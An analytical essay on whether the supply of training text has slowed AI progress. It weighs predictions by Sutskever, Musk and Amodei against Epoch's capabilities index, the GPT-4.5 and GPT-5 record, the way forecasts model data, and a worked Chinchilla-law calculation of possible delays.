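Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the best-known statement in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He said that the field had reached "peak data", since there is only one internet, and that pre-training as people knew it would end. He compared data to fossil fuel. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of personal notes, he thinks a hundredfold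 increase in computation would help but would not transform what models can do.

Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying that AI training had exhausted "basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year", TRT World reports. He expected developers to turn to synthetic data, with a model writing an essay and then grading it, but he worried that nobody could tell a correct answer from an invented one.

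Musk's claim was wrong if he meant the quantity of text, since the largest disclosed datasets of 2024 were far smaller than the usable part of the web. He may have meant that developers had already collected the best text, which is more plausible but much harder to check. The same article mentions a paper suggesting that public data could run out by 2026. That paper was probably Epoch's forecast, in which 2026 was the earliest date in the range and 2028 was the central estimate.

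### The record since then

Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. These are some of the models that held the top score:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before Sutskever's talk and by almost 25 in the 21 months after it. Epoch's analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, before the talk. After that, the index rose about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than it had previously, and it was still rising at about that rate in September 2026. Scores vary a little between editions of the index, but the differences are too small to hide a slowdown.

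Scores on some individual benchmarks rose even more steeply. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, went from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. This jump is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because OpenAI audited the benchmark and announced in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions.

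Judging by benchmarks, then, anyone who expected a data shortage to slow AI as a whole by 2026 was wrong. Amodei's guess has held up well. In a second interview with Patel, three years after the first, he said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He told the Financial Times much the same, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*. He sells the technology, but the index supports him. He sounded less sure in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, where he put the chance that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years at 20 or 25%. That figure covers a halt from any cause, so it can't replace the missing 10%.

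Sutskever's prediction is harder to score because he said that one method of making progress would run out, not that progress would stop. To test his prediction, we have to look at how developers achieved the gains.

### Did developers run into a limit and go around it?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. It improved on earlier models mostly through more pre-training. GPT-5 followed in August and did much better on most benchmarks. Yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less computation than GPT-4.5 across all stages of training, though OpenAI has published neither figure. If so, GPT-5 broke with the earlier pattern, in which each main GPT model took far more training computation than the last. Much of GPT-5's advantage came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and from letting the model reason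 for longer.

One explanation is that data was no obstacle. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was new, so a small amount of computation brought large gains, while companies had already invested in pre-training for years. A company with a fixed budget would have moved money to the newer method even if it had unlimited new text. It would also have had reason to prefer a smaller model. GPT-4.5 was slow and very expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within months.

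The other explanation is that data was an obstacle and developers found a way around it. On this account, extra pre-training had started to bring disappointing gains because good text was scarce, and developers shifted to a method that needs relatively little of it in time to keep the index rising.

Both explanations predict the same index scores. The index measures the combined result of pre-training, post-training and longer reasoning, so faster progress in one can hide a slowdown in another. It also can't show how fast AI would have improved if text had been plentiful. Many of its benchmarks test mathematics, programming and science, where practice against a verifier works best, so a data shortage that held models back at writing eulogies or advising tenants would hardly have affected the index.

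The best evidence that data was an obstacle comes from people who trained GPT-4.5, because they had seen the results of the run and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with their own product. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the team said that computation had been the main limit for models up to GPT-4, but that some aspects of the data had become the limit with GPT-4.5. They said that computation was growing much faster than data, so further progress would need algorithms that learn more from the same text.

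However, their account doesn't fit a simple shortage of tokens. A compute-optimal run ten times larger than the estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's biggest model of 2023, would need about 41 trillion tokens, which is below the low end of the range for usable web text. If OpenAI was short of data at around this scale, it was probably short of particular kinds of text, or of text good enough to be worth training on. That would make Sutskever partly right, and it fits with the specialized expert work that laboratories have been buying since.

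Amodei had hinted at the same change in his 2023 interview. He said that if next-token prediction stopped working, he would turn to some form of reinforcement learning, which would slow developers down a bit because they would have to design the rewards. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, although next-token prediction hadn't stopped working, and the index shows no sign of the delay.

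Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, suggests that better data selection has reduced the need for more text. Its example is Olmo 3.1 Think, which it describes as comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Olmo has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of the 3 trillion the report gives for Grok 4. But in the report's own chart, Olmo 3 scored 78.1% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and Grok 4 scored 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many questions wrong. Careful selection can make a small model much more capable, but this comparison doesn't show that it can replace scale.

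A laboratory could settle the matter by training a much larger base model on the text it already has and measuring how much higher its loss is than the scaling law predicts for fresh text. Leading laboratories have probably run versions of this experiment but haven't published the results. Until they do, the most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning was attractive enough for developers to adopt it anyway, and a growing shortage of good text made the decision easier.

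### How forecasts treat data

Forecasters could treat data as a limit that stops progress, treat it as a cost that rises as text gets scarcer, or leave it out. Few prominent forecasts assume a hard limit.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does not model data scarcity as a separate limit. Its model projects AI ability from "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Efficiency improves as researchers and, later, AI systems do more research, though limited computation for experiments can slow this work. A better dataset can enter the model only as an improvement in efficiency.

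Forecasts that extend past trends partly account for data scarcity, because those trends already include whatever trouble developers had with data. But developers had plenty of unused text for most of that period, so extending the trends assumes that substitutes for new text will keep arriving as fast as developers need them. This assumption has held since 2024, but that is only two years of evidence.

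Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also treats computation as the main factor, calling its scaling "the key to AI progress," and names data and better algorithms as other crucial factors. Epoch's study of scaling comes closer to treating data as a limit, since it estimates how large a training run the data supply would allow. But the estimate has a very wide range, because nobody knows how much video or synthetic data will add.

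The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, considers it plausible that progress could slow by 2030 because of bottlenecks in data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate as AI speeds up AI research. The report doesn't say how much a lack of data would slow progress. Stanford's AI Index repeats Epoch's dates for when text will run out, and finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for the loss in pre-training.

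The AI100 report of November 2026 has the most pessimistic wording. AI100 is a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired this year's panel of twelve. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists as a key finding that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and thinks computation for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects developers to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

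That raises the cost of AI progress but does not cap it. The panel also found that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. The two findings are consistent if developers can keep switching methods, as they did with GPT-5. Computation must also be limited mainly by price, because Stanford's AI Index estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

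### How much does the treatment of data matter?

A small calculation shows when leaving data out would spoil a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects some ability to appear once models reach a certain loss, and works out the date from the growth of computation alone. The question is how much later the ability would arrive if text were limited. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The largest training run at the start of 2024 used 5 × 10^25 operations, and the largest run grows fourfold a year.
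- The forecaster assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of text required doubles every year, from 13 trillion tokens.
- The supply of usable human text was 300 trillion effective tokens at the start of 2024 and grows 3% a year. Developers can use all of it, and the figure already includes the benefit of repeating text.
- The loss follows the Chinchilla law with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-fitted. When text runs short, developers put all their extra computation into larger models.
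- The fivefold gain in data efficiency, where it applies, works like having five times as much text. It costs no computation and is available from the beginning.
- Nothing else affects ability. There is no reinforcement learning, no synthetic data and no video.

The amount of text required grows by a factor of 2 a year and the supply by a factor of 1.03, so the number of years until they meet is:

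log(300/13)/log(2/1.03) ≈ 4.7

That puts the meeting point in late 2028. A fivefold gain adds log(5)/log(2/1.03), or about 2.4 years, which moves it to early 2031. A forecaster who treated data as a hard ceiling would predict that progress from pre-training would nearly stop at that point, because the supply would grow by only 3% a year.

But developers can still train larger models after that, so models could gain the ability without more text. The table shows when that would happen.

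| Date if text were unlimited | Date with limited text | Date with limited text and a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | Three weeks later | No delay |
| Start of 2032 | Mid-2034 | No delay |
| Start of 2034 | After 2070 | Early 2035 |

The shortage hardly matters for an ability expected in 2030, because the developer can train a model about 2.5 times larger than planned on less than half the planned text, with only 9% more computation. An ability expected in 2032 requires a model about 300 times larger than planned and 37 times as much computation, which delays it by more than two and a half years. For an ability expected in 2034, no model is large enough, because the loss from limited text alone is higher than the target. It would stay higher until the supply of text reached about 1,260 trillion tokens, which would take until the 2070s at 3% growth a year.

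So data can go from a negligible constraint to something like a hard limit within a few years. A forecast to 2030 can leave data out with little harm, but a forecast to the mid-2030s depends heavily on its assumptions about data efficiency. The growth rate of the text supply hardly matters by comparison. If the supply grew 7% a year instead of 3%, demand would catch up with it only about four months later.

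The calculation behind these dates extends the Chinchilla law to training runs millions of times larger than the experiments it was based on, so the dates are not predictions. The later dates depend on differences in loss of less than 0.01, and nobody knows whether differences that small would affect what a model can do. Computing power may also fall short before those dates, since fourfold annual growth until 2034 would mean training runs about 260 times larger than Epoch thought feasible by 2030.

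The most important assumption is that the fivefold gain requires no extra computation. If it did, the gain would help a developer much less. Leaving out reinforcement learning, by contrast, makes the forecast more pessimistic. Since 2024, reinforcement learning has supplied much of the improvement that this calculation expects from pre-training alone. If that continues, the ability could arrive before the loss reaches its target.
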